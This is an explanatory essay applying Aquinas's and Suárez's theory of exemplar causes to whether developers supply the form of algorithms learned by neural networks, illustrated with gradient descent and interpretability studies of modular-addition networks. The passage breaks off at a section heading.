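# Exemplar Causes and Makers Who Do Not Know the Form They Produced

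## Forms, makers and the question about trained networks

In the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), an exemplar cause is a form that a maker intends a product to imitate when he acts for an end he has set himself. A form is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The form of a house is the arrangement that makes timber and brick a house rather than a heap. Aquinas held that the builder has this arrangement in mind before he starts work, and that the finished house is a likeness of it.

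The account fits most of what people make, but it fits artificial neural networks less obviously. The developers of a network choose its general layout, the examples it will learn from and a measure of its mistakes, then run an automatic process that adjusts the network until the mistakes are few. The trained network turns inputs into outputs by a procedure that nobody wrote down and that the developers usually cannot state. Did they still supply its exemplar? Any answer applies Aquinas's texts to a case he never considered. It also requires some knowledge of Aristotle, from whom Aquinas took his scheme of causes, and of what happens during training.

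### The four causes of a house

Aristotle observed in *Physics, Book II* that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguished four kinds of cause that a good answer may give. The material cause of a house is what it comes from and still consists of, the bricks and beams. Its formal cause is their arrangement as a house. Its efficient cause, to use the later name, is the source of the change, here the builder. Its final cause is the end for which the builder works, such as shelter. One thing can have several kinds of cause at once, as bronze and the sculptor's art are both causes of a statue in different ways.

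Aristotle wanted the most precise cause in each case. A man builds a house because he is a builder, but he is able to build because of his art, so the art comes first. "Art" here means reasoned knowledge of how to make something, including why the method works. Other facts about the maker are incidental. Polyclitus made the statue as a sculptor, and his being pale or musical was irrelevant. Aristotle also wanted cause and effect to match in generality, so the cause of a statue is a sculptor, and the cause of this statue is this sculptor.

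In Aristotle's example, the builder knows both the form of the house and its matter. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Aristotle divides this knowledge between two people. The helmsman knows what form a helm should have and prescribes it, while the craftsman knows which wood to use and how to work it. Plato had already said in *Cratylus* that a weaver can judge better than a carpenter whether a piece of wood has the proper form of a shuttle. Neither philosopher requires the maker to be the best judge of the form, but in all of their examples somebody knows it.

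### Art, nature and luck

Things that exist by nature, such as animals, plants and the elements, have within themselves a source of motion and rest. A bed or a coat has no such source insofar as it is a bed or a coat. A dropped bed falls because it is made of wood. The sophist Antiphon argued that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. He concluded that the wood was the bed's real nature and the arrangement merely incidental. Aristotle rejected the general lesson because a thing is more properly what it is once it has its form, and in living things the form passes from parent to offspring. Humans are born from humans, but beds are not born from beds, so the form of a bed has to come each time from someone outside it who has the art of making beds.

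In *Metaphysics* VII.7 Aristotle adds that art produces the things whose form is in the soul of the artist. His main example is a physician, who reasons backwards from health. Health requires a uniform state of the body, that state requires warmth, and the physician can produce warmth by rubbing. Aristotle calls the steps from the form down to the first practicable step "thinking", and the steps from there back up to health "making". In a sense, he says, health comes from health and a house from a house, in that the one with matter comes from the one without matter.

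The same chapter describes a third kind of origin besides art and nature, in which things come about spontaneously or by luck. A patient whom no physician has treated may develop the right warmth and recover. Houses never arise this way, because stones cannot move themselves into the required positions. Health can therefore begin with or without a form in somebody's mind, and examining the healthy body alone might not reveal which had happened.

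### Where the exemplar comes from

The idea that a maker works from a model is older than Aristotle. In *Republic*, Plato says that a craftsman who makes couches or tables looks to the idea of a couch or a table, a single form common to all the things that share the name. No craftsman makes the idea itself. In *Cratylus*, a carpenter whose shuttle breaks while he is making it looks to the form he was following, not to the broken shuttle, to make another. He must give every shuttle the form of a shuttle, but also the character best suited to its own kind of weaving, since some shuttles are for thick cloth and others for thin.

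Plato's *Timaeus* extends the picture to the whole world, which a divine craftsman makes after an unchanging model. This dialogue had the most influence on later thought because it happened to reach readers in Latin. Calcidius translated it in the fourth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus*, his version was for a long time the only text of Plato available in the medieval Latin West.

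Aristotle rejected models that exist apart from things and minds. He argued in *Metaphysics* VII.8 that the begetter is enough to account for the offspring, and that a separate Form set up as a pattern adds nothing. He kept the form in the maker's soul but did not list it as a separate cause. The second cause in the *Physics* is "the form or the archetype".

The Stoic Seneca distinguished form from exemplar most plainly, while reporting views he did not share. In *On the First Cause*, the sixty-fifth of his letters to Lucilius, he lists Aristotle's four causes of a statue and adds a fifth from Plato, the pattern the artist looks to while working, which he calls in Latin the *exemplar*. He labels each cause with a preposition: that out of which the statue comes (the bronze), that by which (the artist), that in which (the form), that toward which (the exemplar) and that on account of which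 (the artist's purpose, perhaps money, fame or piety). He says it makes no difference whether the artist has the exemplar before his eyes or has conceived it within himself.

The difference between "in which" and "toward which" is easiest to see in Seneca's earlier letter 58, *On Being*, where he imagines a painter working on a portrait of Virgil. Virgil's own appearance is the pattern, which Plato calls the idea. It is outside the portrait and prior to it. The form is the shape that the painter takes from the pattern and puts into the portrait.

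Seneca denied that the exemplar was a cause. He thought it was an indispensable tool, like the chisel and the file. If everything a statue could not exist without were a cause of it, he objected, then time, place and motion would be causes too. Boys-Stones argues in *Seneca against Plato* that the two letters are polemics against Platonism, though scholars have often read them as friendly overtures to it. On his reading, letter 58 is deliberately muddled to show Lucilius the danger of verbal distinctions. If he is right, one of the clearest ancient statements of the exemplar as a separate cause was written by someone trying to discredit the idea.

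For Christian writers, the natural place for the models was the mind of God. Augustine argued for this in *De Ideis*, the forty-sixth of his *83 Different Questions*. He held that God did not create without reason, and that a man and a horse cannot have been created on the same plan, so each kind of thing has its own. These plans must exist in the creator's mind, he reasoned, since it would be sacrilege to think that God looked outside himself for guidance. Zavattero's *Theories of Divine Ideas* names Augustine and Pseudo-Dionysius as the two pillars of later medieval doctrine on divine ideas. Aquinas cites Question 46 in *Whether the exemplar cause is anything besides God?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae* that again uses the example of an architect with a house in mind.

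### What training does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The output then goes to units in the next layer. The input might be the pixel values of a picture, and the final output a score for "cat".

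A network's architecture is the number and types of its units and how they are connected. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network of a given architecture computes. Large networks have billions of weights, and developers do not set them by hand. They supply data, which are examples for the network to learn from, and a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. They also choose an optimizer, a rule for changing the weights to reduce the loss. Most optimizers are versions of gradient descent.

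A network with a single weight can show how gradient descent works. Suppose its task is to convert yards into feet, and its output is the weight times the input. The only training example has an input of 2 yards and a target of 6 feet. The weight starts at 1, so the first output is 2, which is 4 too low. The loss is the square of the error, so it starts at 16.

The optimizer uses the slope of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes, to set the direction and size of each adjustment. If the loss for a weight *w* is (2*w* − 6)², its slope is 8*w* − 24. At *w* = 1 the slope is −16, so raising the weight will lower the loss. The optimizer subtracts a small fraction of the slope from the weight. The developer picks this fraction, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The optimizer then repeats the calculation from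 the new weight.

| Updates so far | Weight | Output for 2 yards | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.456 |

After ten updates the weight is about 2.99, and further updates bring it closer to 3. The example, the loss and the update rule determine that number, without anyone typing it in.

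Training a large network is the same operation on a much larger scale. Every weight has its own slope, and the optimizer adjusts all the weights slightly after each batch of examples. In the yards-to-feet case, the developer knew beforehand what procedure the network should end up with and could read it off the weight afterwards. Neither is normally true of a network with billions of weights. Developers know what outputs they want, but they can learn almost nothing from a list of the final weights about how the network produces its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, and they have succeeded for some small networks.

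The *specification* is everything developers fix about a network and its training: architecture, data, loss, optimizer and any written account of how they want the system to behave. The *learned algorithm* is the procedure the trained network carries out. In the example above, it is "multiply by three".

### The candidate answers

A learned algorithm has a form in the sense that it is a specific procedure. Do the developers supply the exemplar of that form?

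One answer is that the developers supply a full exemplar. They chose everything the algorithm came from in order to get one that would do the job, so perhaps they had its form in the relevant sense even though they cannot describe it. A more modest answer is that they supply a generic or partial exemplar, and the rest of the form has some other source. A third answer is that they supply no exemplar. On this view, they had an end, such as accurate translation, and set up a process that reached it, but having an end is not the same as having a form to imitate.

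Generic and partial exemplars are easy to confuse. Suppose a man asks a builder for a family house and has nothing further in mind. His exemplar is generic because it covers the whole building but includes only what any family house must have. It includes a roof, for example, but he has not considered whether the roof is flat or pitched, or whether the house has one storey or three. His neighbour has drawn the ground floor of a house down to the door handles but has not thought about what goes above it. The neighbour's exemplar is partial because it specifies one part of the building exactly and leaves out the rest.

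An exemplar can also be partial by level of structure instead of by location. An engineer might fix the whole load-bearing frame and leave the division into rooms to somebody else. A single plan can be both partial and generic, with a detailed drawing for downstairs and only the word "bedrooms" for upstairs.

Generic and partial exemplars support different answers about a given feature. Asked about the staircase, the first man can say only that a house with more than one storey needs one. The neighbour can answer exactly about the front door but not at all about the attic window. For a network, a generic exemplar would be something like "a program that translates English into French". A partial one might consist of the architecture, which developers know completely, without the procedure that the weights carry out on it.

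Whether a trained network is an artifact in the full sense depends on which answer is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers commonly define an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose. This definition sets three conditions: intentional production, modification of some material, and a purpose. Wood shavings fail the first condition because the carver makes them only as a by-product of carving something else. A path that people wear into the grass by walking to the vegetable garden is a harder case, since it may look exactly like one that someone laid out deliberately.

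A network as a whole seems to meet all three conditions, since companies spend large sums to produce one and have definite uses for it. The learned algorithm inside it is a less clear case. The standard definition goes back to Aristotle's view that a product of craft has its origin in the form in its maker's mind, but something can meet the three conditions without originating in this way. Aristotle's physics may allow for this difference. *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, a chapter on his theory of artifacts, distinguishes what is "artificially caused" from what is an "artefact", which leaves open that art might produce things that are not artifacts proper.

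The answer also bears on whether the form of a learned algorithm expresses anyone's intention. Someone who buys a house and finds a small window between two inside rooms can ask the architect what it is for. An interpretability researcher who finds an unexpected component in a network can often discover what it does, but may still want to know whether anybody intended it. If the developers supplied a full exemplar, they intended the component, though they could not have said so. If they supplied a generic exemplar, they intended only that something should do the job. If they supplied a partial one, it depends on whether the component belongs to the part the exemplar covers. If they supplied no exemplar, the component may serve their purposes well without their having intended it.

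## What makes a form an exemplar

Aquinas's definition of an exemplar requires imitation, intention and an end that the maker sets himself. It comes from *Question Three* of *De Veritate* (*On Truth*), a collection of disputed questions from early in his career. In this article he discusses whether God has ideas, and he uses "idea" and "exemplar" for the same thing. He explains what an idea is with examples of painters and other artists, so the definition covers human makers too.

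He needs all these qualifications because many forms resemble a product, or even help produce it, without being exemplars. He first separates three meanings of "the form of a thing," then uses a few test cases to narrow down the one he wants.

### Three meanings of "the form of a thing"

The phrase can refer to the form from which a thing gets its own form, as when one flame lights another. Aquinas does not call this form the idea of the effect, because effects often fall short of it, especially when the agent is an equivocal cause, one whose effect does not share its form in the same sense. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) gives an example in *De Causa Exemplari* (1597), the twenty-fifth of his *Metaphysical Disputations*. Sunlight can produce heat, he says, but it is not the idea of heat, because it neither has the form of heat nor represents it.

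The phrase can also refer to the form by which a thing is what it is, as the shape of a statue is the form of the bronze. Like Seneca, Aquinas distinguishes this form, which is part of the thing, from the idea, which is separate from it. An exemplar fits only the remaining meaning, the form according to which someone makes a thing and which the thing imitates.

A learned algorithm is the form of a trained network roughly as a statue's shape is the form of its bronze. The network has that form whether or not anyone had it in mind.

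Suárez warned that the three meanings need not refer to three different forms. The form of a fire makes it a fire, produces the next fire and is what the next fire resembles. But it is not an exemplar, so a product's resemblance to its source is not enough to make the source's form an exemplar.

### Likeness, intention and the end

A product resembles its exemplar in an unusual way. In *Whether the exemplar cause is anything besides God?*, Aquinas contrasts the way a son resembles his father, whose nature he shares, with the way a material house resembles the house in an architect's mind. *Suarez on Art Production* (Renemann, 2004) discusses a difficulty raised by Bartolomeo Mastri and Bonaventura Belluto, two seventeenth-century followers of John Duns Scotus. They argued that a thought has no windows or height, so a builder can hardly be making his house resemble a thought, and concluded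 that he imitates the house he is thinking of. Suárez held that the builder does imitate the thought, but that the likeness is one of representation. If the thought represents a house with eight windows, he builds one with eight windows. On either account, a developer's exemplar would not have to look like a list of weights. It could be a series of steps she had in mind, provided that the trained network carried them out.

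The maker must also intend the likeness. Aquinas observes that painters often produce a picture resembling someone they did not intend to paint. He says they have not formed the picture "according to" that person, because the phrase implies direction to an end.

Suppose a developer knows the schoolbook method of adding long numbers column by column. She trains a network on examples of addition without caring how it reaches the answers, and it learns to use exactly that method. Aquinas's test requires the maker to intend the match between the form in her head and the product. She did not, so the method in her head was not the exemplar.

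The network need not have come to use the method by chance. For Aquinas, chance events happen in only a few instances, while nature does the same thing always or nearly always. If the developer repeated the training a hundred times and got column addition in ninety-nine of them, chance would be a poor explanation. She still would not have shown that she supplied an exemplar, because a process can be uniform and directed to an end even if the thing that carries it out did not choose that end.

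Aquinas compares natural things to an arrow, which flies towards a definite target that the archer chose. He believes that natural things also work towards ends that an intellect has fixed for them, and he concludes that the form of such an agent is not an exemplar merely because the product resembles it. For example, he denies that a father's form is the exemplar of his son, even though human beings reliably beget human beings and the son has the same kind of form as his father, which is a closer likeness than any house has to a plan. The father may have wanted a child, but he did not arrange for human beings to have human offspring.

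The same condition explains why Aquinas thinks some philosophers cannot believe in ideas. The Epicureans held that everything happens by chance, which rules out intention. Empedocles and others held that everything happens by natural necessity, and an agent that acts by necessity does not set its own end. According to Aquinas, Plato introduced the ideas to avoid both opinions.

In this respect gradient descent resembles the arrow. It reliably reduces the loss, but developers chose the loss. If a learned algorithm has an exemplar, we should therefore look for it in the developers, who set the end, and not in the optimizer. But the developers may not have supplied one either, since the case of the father shows that someone can deliberately start a process, knowing what kind of thing will come of it, without supplying the exemplar of the result.

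Aquinas does not always use the word so strictly. In *Whether the exemplar cause is anything besides God?* he allows that one created thing may be called the exemplar of another because the two are alike, either in species or by some kind of imitation. Meinert (2013), in *In Duobus Modis*, regards the form of a natural agent as an exemplar only in an improper sense. In the loose sense, the schoolbook method would be an exemplar of the network that turned out to use it. We can tell whether the developers intended the form only by using the strict sense.

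### Why a maker needs an exemplar

In *God's Ideas*, the fifteenth question of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that makers need such forms. He says that unless a thing comes about by chance, its form must be the goal of the process that produces it. An agent can act for the sake of a form only if it already has a likeness of it. Natural agents, such as a fire that kindles another fire, have the likeness in their own nature. Agents that act through understanding, such as builders, have it in their minds.

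This argument challenges anyone who says that developers supply no exemplar. If a learned algorithm does not arise by chance, some agent should have had a likeness of its form beforehand. The developers did not have it by nature, as a father has human nature, so either they had it in their understanding or some other agent had it. A third possibility is that the process aimed at a form less specific than that of the resulting algorithm. Someone might also reject the argument's opening premise and hold that a process can reliably produce a form that was nobody's end.

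In *Whether the exemplar cause is anything besides God?* Aquinas writes that a maker needs an exemplar so that the effect may receive a determinate form. The craftsman gives his material one definite form rather than another because of the exemplar before him.

Suárez explains why this applies to thinking agents in particular. A fire's nature limits it to certain effects, while a builder's nature leaves him able to use the same stone for a barn or a chapel. His will determines whether he acts, but his intellect has to determine what he makes, and it needs an exemplar to do so.

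A supposed exemplar can therefore fail to be one because it leaves too much of the form undetermined. If a developer's idea of the product is compatible with many different algorithms, and something else determines which one the network learns, her idea fills the role of an exemplar only in part. This leaves open how much of the form an exemplar must determine.

Aquinas agrees with Seneca that the exemplar may be outside the craftsman or within him. Renemann (2010), in *The Mind's Focus as an Efficient Cause*, finds that scholastic writers abandoned this view from Pedro da Fonseca onwards, if not earlier. Fonseca thought that outside models only help an artist form or retain the exemplar in his mind. Suárez agreed, and added that builders who could conceive a house exactly and keep it in mind would not need a model.

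Meinert reads Aquinas himself as holding much the same view, that an outside exemplar affects the product only through the exemplar in the artist's mind. *Question Three* gives this reading some support, since Aquinas remarks there that an artist whose exemplar is outside him receives from it the form by which he acts. The point will matter for training data because, if Meinert is right, the data cannot be an outside exemplar for developers who have not taken in its form.

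### How an exemplar causes

An exemplar does not fit easily among Aristotle's four causes. It resembles a formal cause because it accounts for what the product is like, but it is not in the product. It also has no effect unless somebody acts on it for some end.

According to *Aquinas on the divine ideas as exemplar causes (review)* (2009), Doolan (2008) holds that exemplars exercise formal causality but also involve efficient and final causality, because they produce things. Doolan also stresses that some of God's ideas are not exemplars, since they do not act as causes. Aquinas makes this distinction in *God’s Ideas*, where God has exemplars of the things he makes at some time, but only conceptions of the things he knows and never makes. Exemplars belong to practical knowledge, which is directed to making or doing something. By the same standard, an architect's unbuilt designs are not exemplars,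 however detailed they are.

Meinert finds two stages in how a human maker's idea works. The idea is first an end, when a builder thinks of a house and wants to bring it about. Once he has decided to build it, the idea guides his will and becomes the measure of what he makes. It acts as an exemplar cause only at this second stage.

The house is an end only in a limited sense, however. Meinert cites a passage in *De Potentia*, another of Aquinas's sets of disputed questions, where Aquinas says that the form of the house is the end of the builder's operation but not of his intention, which has the further aim of a place to live. Aquinas concludes that not every end is a form. This supports the view that developers might have had an end but no exemplar. They could want accurate translation without having a translation algorithm in mind, much as a person can want shelter without having thought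 of any particular house, or even of a house rather than a tent.

Meinert's main claim is that an exemplar always works as an instrument, a cause that acts by being moved by another. Aquinas's example of an instrument is an axe, which cuts because it is sharp but makes a couch only because a craftsman is using it. Meinert thinks ideas have the same double action. By itself, an idea only informs the mind. When the will uses it, the idea also gives a form to something outside the mind, an effect beyond its own power. He admits that Aquinas never calls an idea an instrument and presents his argument as conjecture.

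Meinert considers three objections. One is that the will follows the idea as a guide rather than using it as a tool. He replies that the will does both. The intellect determines what the will aims at, and the will then uses the intellect and the maker's other powers to achieve that aim.

Another objection is that instruments are efficient causes, through which an agent produces its effect, whereas an exemplar is a formal cause. Meinert answers that God also uses creatures as instruments in other kinds of causality, and that Aquinas describes the form by which an agent acts as a medium between agent and effect. This is his weakest reply, because Aquinas expressly divides agent causes into principal and instrumental, and Meinert has to infer from hints that the division extends to other kinds of cause.

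The remaining objection is that an exemplar cannot exemplify anything until the product exists, so it comes too late to be an instrument of production. Meinert replies that the exemplar helps cause the product's coming to be, by making it a thing of one nature rather than another, and must therefore be prior to it.

This last reply has a consequence for developers whether or not exemplars are instruments. Suppose a researcher works out the algorithm that a network has learned and recognises it as exactly what she would have wanted. The form she now has in mind matches the product, but it cannot have been the exemplar because she acquired it from the product.

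Suárez rejected the classification that Doolan and Meinert find in Aquinas. He placed exemplars under efficient causes because he thought an exemplar and the form inside a product share little except the name. A craftsman needs three things to produce something: his art, his will and the power to carry out the work. Suárez counted the will as an efficient cause because it moves that power. The art directs the same power by means of an exemplar, so he counted the exemplar as an efficient cause too. In his view, the exemplar completes the craftsman as an agent, much as heat completes a fire.

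He also distinguished exemplars from ends more sharply than Meinert does. An end attracts the will because it is good, while an exemplar determines the action because it is a form. The same thing can be both. When somebody paints Christ in order to represent him, Christ is an end of the work as well as its exemplar. But a craftsman who first makes a small model of a building uses the model only as a measure. He wants the building to match it, but that is not his purpose in building.

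Because Suárez held that an exemplar must direct the work, he denied that human beings have exemplars of natural things. We can form a true concept of an oak, but we cannot produce an oak by art. We can only bring natural causes together and let them act, as when a forester plants an acorn in good soil. The forester knows what an oak is and intends to get one, but his concept of an oak does not direct its growth. Training a model looks partly like this and partly like building, since developers design much of the process but let an automatic rule change the weights.

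### Whether the maker must know the exemplar

The definition in *Question Three* does not mention knowledge. One of the preliminary arguments in the same article includes the remark that an intellectual agent has a plan of his work within him, because "otherwise, he would not know what he was doing". Aquinas accepts the argument's conclusion, that God has ideas, but does not repeat the remark in his own reply.

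On its own, the remark implies that one needs a plan to know what one is doing, but it leaves open how fully one has to know it. A developer training a translation program knows that she is making a translator, but she doesn't know which procedure the network will use to handle verbs.

Aquinas is more definite in *God's Ideas*, where he distinguishes what a person understands from the mental form by which he understands it, and says that an idea is something the maker understands. If he is right, a form at work in the maker's mind cannot be an exemplar unless the maker understands it. Aquinas adds that a craftsman understands the house when he understands its form as it exists in matter, and understands the idea of the house when he is aware of that form as something he is thinking about.

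Suárez pointed out that if a builder must understand his idea as an idea, he would seem to need to think about his own thinking while he lays bricks. But experience suggests, Suárez said, that people do not constantly reflect in this way while they are writing or building.

Suárez's solution depends on his unusual view that the exemplar is the craftsman's act of thinking, which represents the thing to be made. Many scholastics identified the exemplar with the thing the craftsman has in mind. Suárez rejected this because the thing a builder has in mind is the house he is going to build, and a house cannot be its own cause or measure. In Renemann's translation, Suárez calls the act of thinking "a light which goes before", showing the way to the end of the work.

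An act of thinking can guide someone who is not paying attention to it. Suárez therefore denied that being known is part of what makes something an exemplar. But he held that an exemplar can cause something only if the maker knows it in some way, and that, other things being equal, it causes better the better the maker knows it. During the work, the implicit awareness that accompanies every act of thought is enough. The craftsman reflects explicitly on his idea when he uses it with full care to measure and define the form he will give the product.

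Mastri and Belluto thought this was not enough, because if an idea did not have to be known, animals and lifeless things might have ideas too. They also pointed out that a builder compares his work with his plan. He might say that the house he wanted was not so wide, or that it was square. To make this comparison, he must have the planned house explicitly in view. Suárez can answer the point about animals, since he requires an exemplar to be an act of intellect. The point about comparison is stronger, though it may show only that a builder needs explicit knowledge when he checks his work.

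Suárez allows that a maker can have an exemplar without attending to his own thought of it. His builder is still thinking of the house, even if he is not thinking about the fact that he is thinking of it. A developer who cannot state the learned algorithm may never have had a thought that represented it. If so, Suárez's account does not support the defence that the developer had the algorithm's exemplar without being aware of it.

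Renemann's interpretation would give the developers more latitude. He argues that Suárez did away with preconceptions, at least for a perfect artist, and that the exemplar is a kind of focus that directs the artist while the work takes shape. The concept therefore takes at least as long to form as the work takes to produce. Renemann's example is the impressionists, who came to see violet in snow as they painted it, not beforehand.

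If that is how exemplars work, a maker need not have the finished form in mind at the start. But Suárez's text does not entirely support this interpretation, since he also writes of craftsmen who conceive the form of a thing in their minds before they make it. And even on Renemann's reading, the artist's thought controls the work throughout. Developers may watch the loss fall and stop a training run that is going badly, but they do not direct each change to the weights by thinking about the procedure that is forming.

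Suárez gives them better support in a passage about the limits of human planning. A human craftsman never fully conceives the individual object he will make, because some of its features will depend on circumstances. A potter may intend a round bowl with a narrow foot without thinking about the exact thickness of the clay at each point. Suárez still grants such a craftsman an exemplar, but it covers only what he intends, and if he conceives the product vaguely, what he intends is equally vague. A developer with only a general idea of a network might therefore have an exemplar, though a generic one.

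### A checklist for developers

The developers of a network can turn these conditions into questions about their own work. The questions about likeness, intention and the end come directly from the definition in *Question Three*. The question about what settled the form rests on Aquinas's claim that an exemplar gives the effect a determinate form, and on Suárez's requirement that the exemplar direct the work. The question about knowledge is the most open to dispute. Developers may also have to answer several times, since they might say yes about "a program that translates" and no about the particular steps the program uses to translate.

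1. **Likeness:** Before training produced the algorithm, did we have a form in mind, or look to one outside us, that the algorithm resembles?
2. **Intention:** Did we mean the algorithm to have that form, or does it merely turn out to have it?
3. **End:** Did we set the end for which we wanted the form?
4. **Determination:** Did the form direct our work, so that it explains why the network learned this algorithm and not another that would have served as well?
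5. **Knowledge:** Did we understand the form well enough to be guided by it, even if we were not always thinking about it?

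## What developers specify and what training settles

Developers can compare the form they had in mind with the form their network acquired only if somebody has worked out the algorithm it learned. Researchers have done this for some small networks, and the most studied of these learn modular addition, which is addition on a dial. Four hours after 11 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so 11 + 4 = 3 modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 uses a dial with 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112. You add as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

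*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of a network that does this. Others have since disputed part of it, but it is still a good starting point because it sets out both what the researchers chose and what the network learned.

### The specification

The network was a tiny, single-layer transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer first turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which here had 128 entries. A mechanism called attention then combines information from the different inputs, and a block of simple units processes the result. Nanda and colleagues used 512 of these units. Their choices imply roughly 227,000 weights.

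There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56, or even that either is a quantity. The network scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counted as its choice.

The researchers used a common version of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and made 40,000 passes through the training examples. They also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the loss enough.

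That is essentially the whole specification, apart from the random starting weights. The examples determine which sums are correct, but the specification contains no method for working them out.

### The learned algorithm

The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes and then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that a general method had been forming gradually alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay favoured the general method because that method worked with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never switched to the general method.

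The general method treats numbers as angles. Imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a dial, so that the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 360°/113. The embedding records the cosine and sine of this angle, which give the horizontal and vertical position of the point. The network then combines the positions of *a* and *b* according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

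sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The results give the position of the sum on the dial. Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because an angle of 370° is the same as an angle of 10°. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the *c* equal to *a* + *b* on the dial gets the highest score.

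A clock face is small enough to do by hand. It has 12 positions, with 12 o'clock counting as 0, so *w* is 30°. To add 11 and 4:

1. The number 11 lies at 330°, with cosine 0.87 and sine −0.5. The number 4 lies at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87.
2. The cosine of the sum is 0.87 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.87 = 0. The sine of the sum is (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.
3. The score for each *c* is therefore 0 × cos(30°*c*) + 1 × sin(30°*c*), or just the sine of 30°*c*.

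| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | **1** | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |

The answer 3 scores highest, but 2 and 4 come close. On a dial with 113 positions the neighbours would come much closer, with scores above 0.998. The network solves this by using several dials at once, each with the numbers in a different order. The main network in the study used five, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial with frequency 14, moving from one number to the next takes you 14 places round instead of one. A wrong answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on that dial, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 on the dial with frequency 35. The network adds up the scores from all five dials, and only the right answer scores high on every one.

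### How the researchers found it

Nobody wrote this procedure, and although the researchers knew trigonometry, their specification doesn't mention angles. Tom Lieberum, one of the team, found the first clue when he noticed repeating wave patterns in a trained network's internal activity. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights.

The team tested the explanation by interfering with the network. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss a lot, while keeping only those five frequencies lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relied on those frequencies and that most of the rest was noise.

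The network's method resembles mathematics the researchers already knew, so they can answer yes to part of the question about likeness. But they cannot say they intended the method, because they learned that the network used those identities only by studying it after training. Whether learning this later can make up for not knowing it beforehand is a separate question.

### A second procedure for the same task

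The same examples can lead to a different method if the architecture changes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 59. The procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock, has to multiply a number that depends on *a* by a number that depends on *b*. Attention gives a transformer a way to do this. In some networks, the researchers kept attention constant so that it could not multiply. These networks still learned to add, using a different procedure that the researchers called the Pizza.

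The Pizza also begins by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint of *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle, where the toppings would be. In the clock-face example, the midpoint of 11 and 4 has coordinates (0.18, 0.18), so its angle is 45°, half the 90° angle of the correct answer, 3. The midpoint always lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite, so the network has to double the midpoint's angle to get the answer.

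The network can do this approximately with absolute values, which units that turn negative sums into zero can easily compute. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), the network can calculate |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. For 11 and 4, the results are 0 and 0.26. They point in the direction of 3 on the dial, as the Clock's 0 and 1 did, although the vector they form is shorter. The score for 3 is now 0.26, compared with 0.22 for 2 and 4.

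The faintness depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 2 + 1, which also makes 3, the midpoint is near the rim and the winning score is 0.97. For 11 + 5 the two points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The midpoint for 10 + 4 is also the centre, although the sum is different. With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the network again needs several circles to handle them. When Zhong and colleagues cut one such network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

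This weakness helped the researchers tell the procedures apart. In the network with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between *a* and *b*, as expected if it used the Pizza procedure. When they isolated each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

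They then trained many networks with intermediate strengths of attention. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weak attention the Pizza. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Networks on both sides had perfect accuracy on the test pairs, so no one could have told from the answers alone which procedure a network was using.

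Many networks fit neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles, and the share was lower for deeper networks. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

### One algorithm or two

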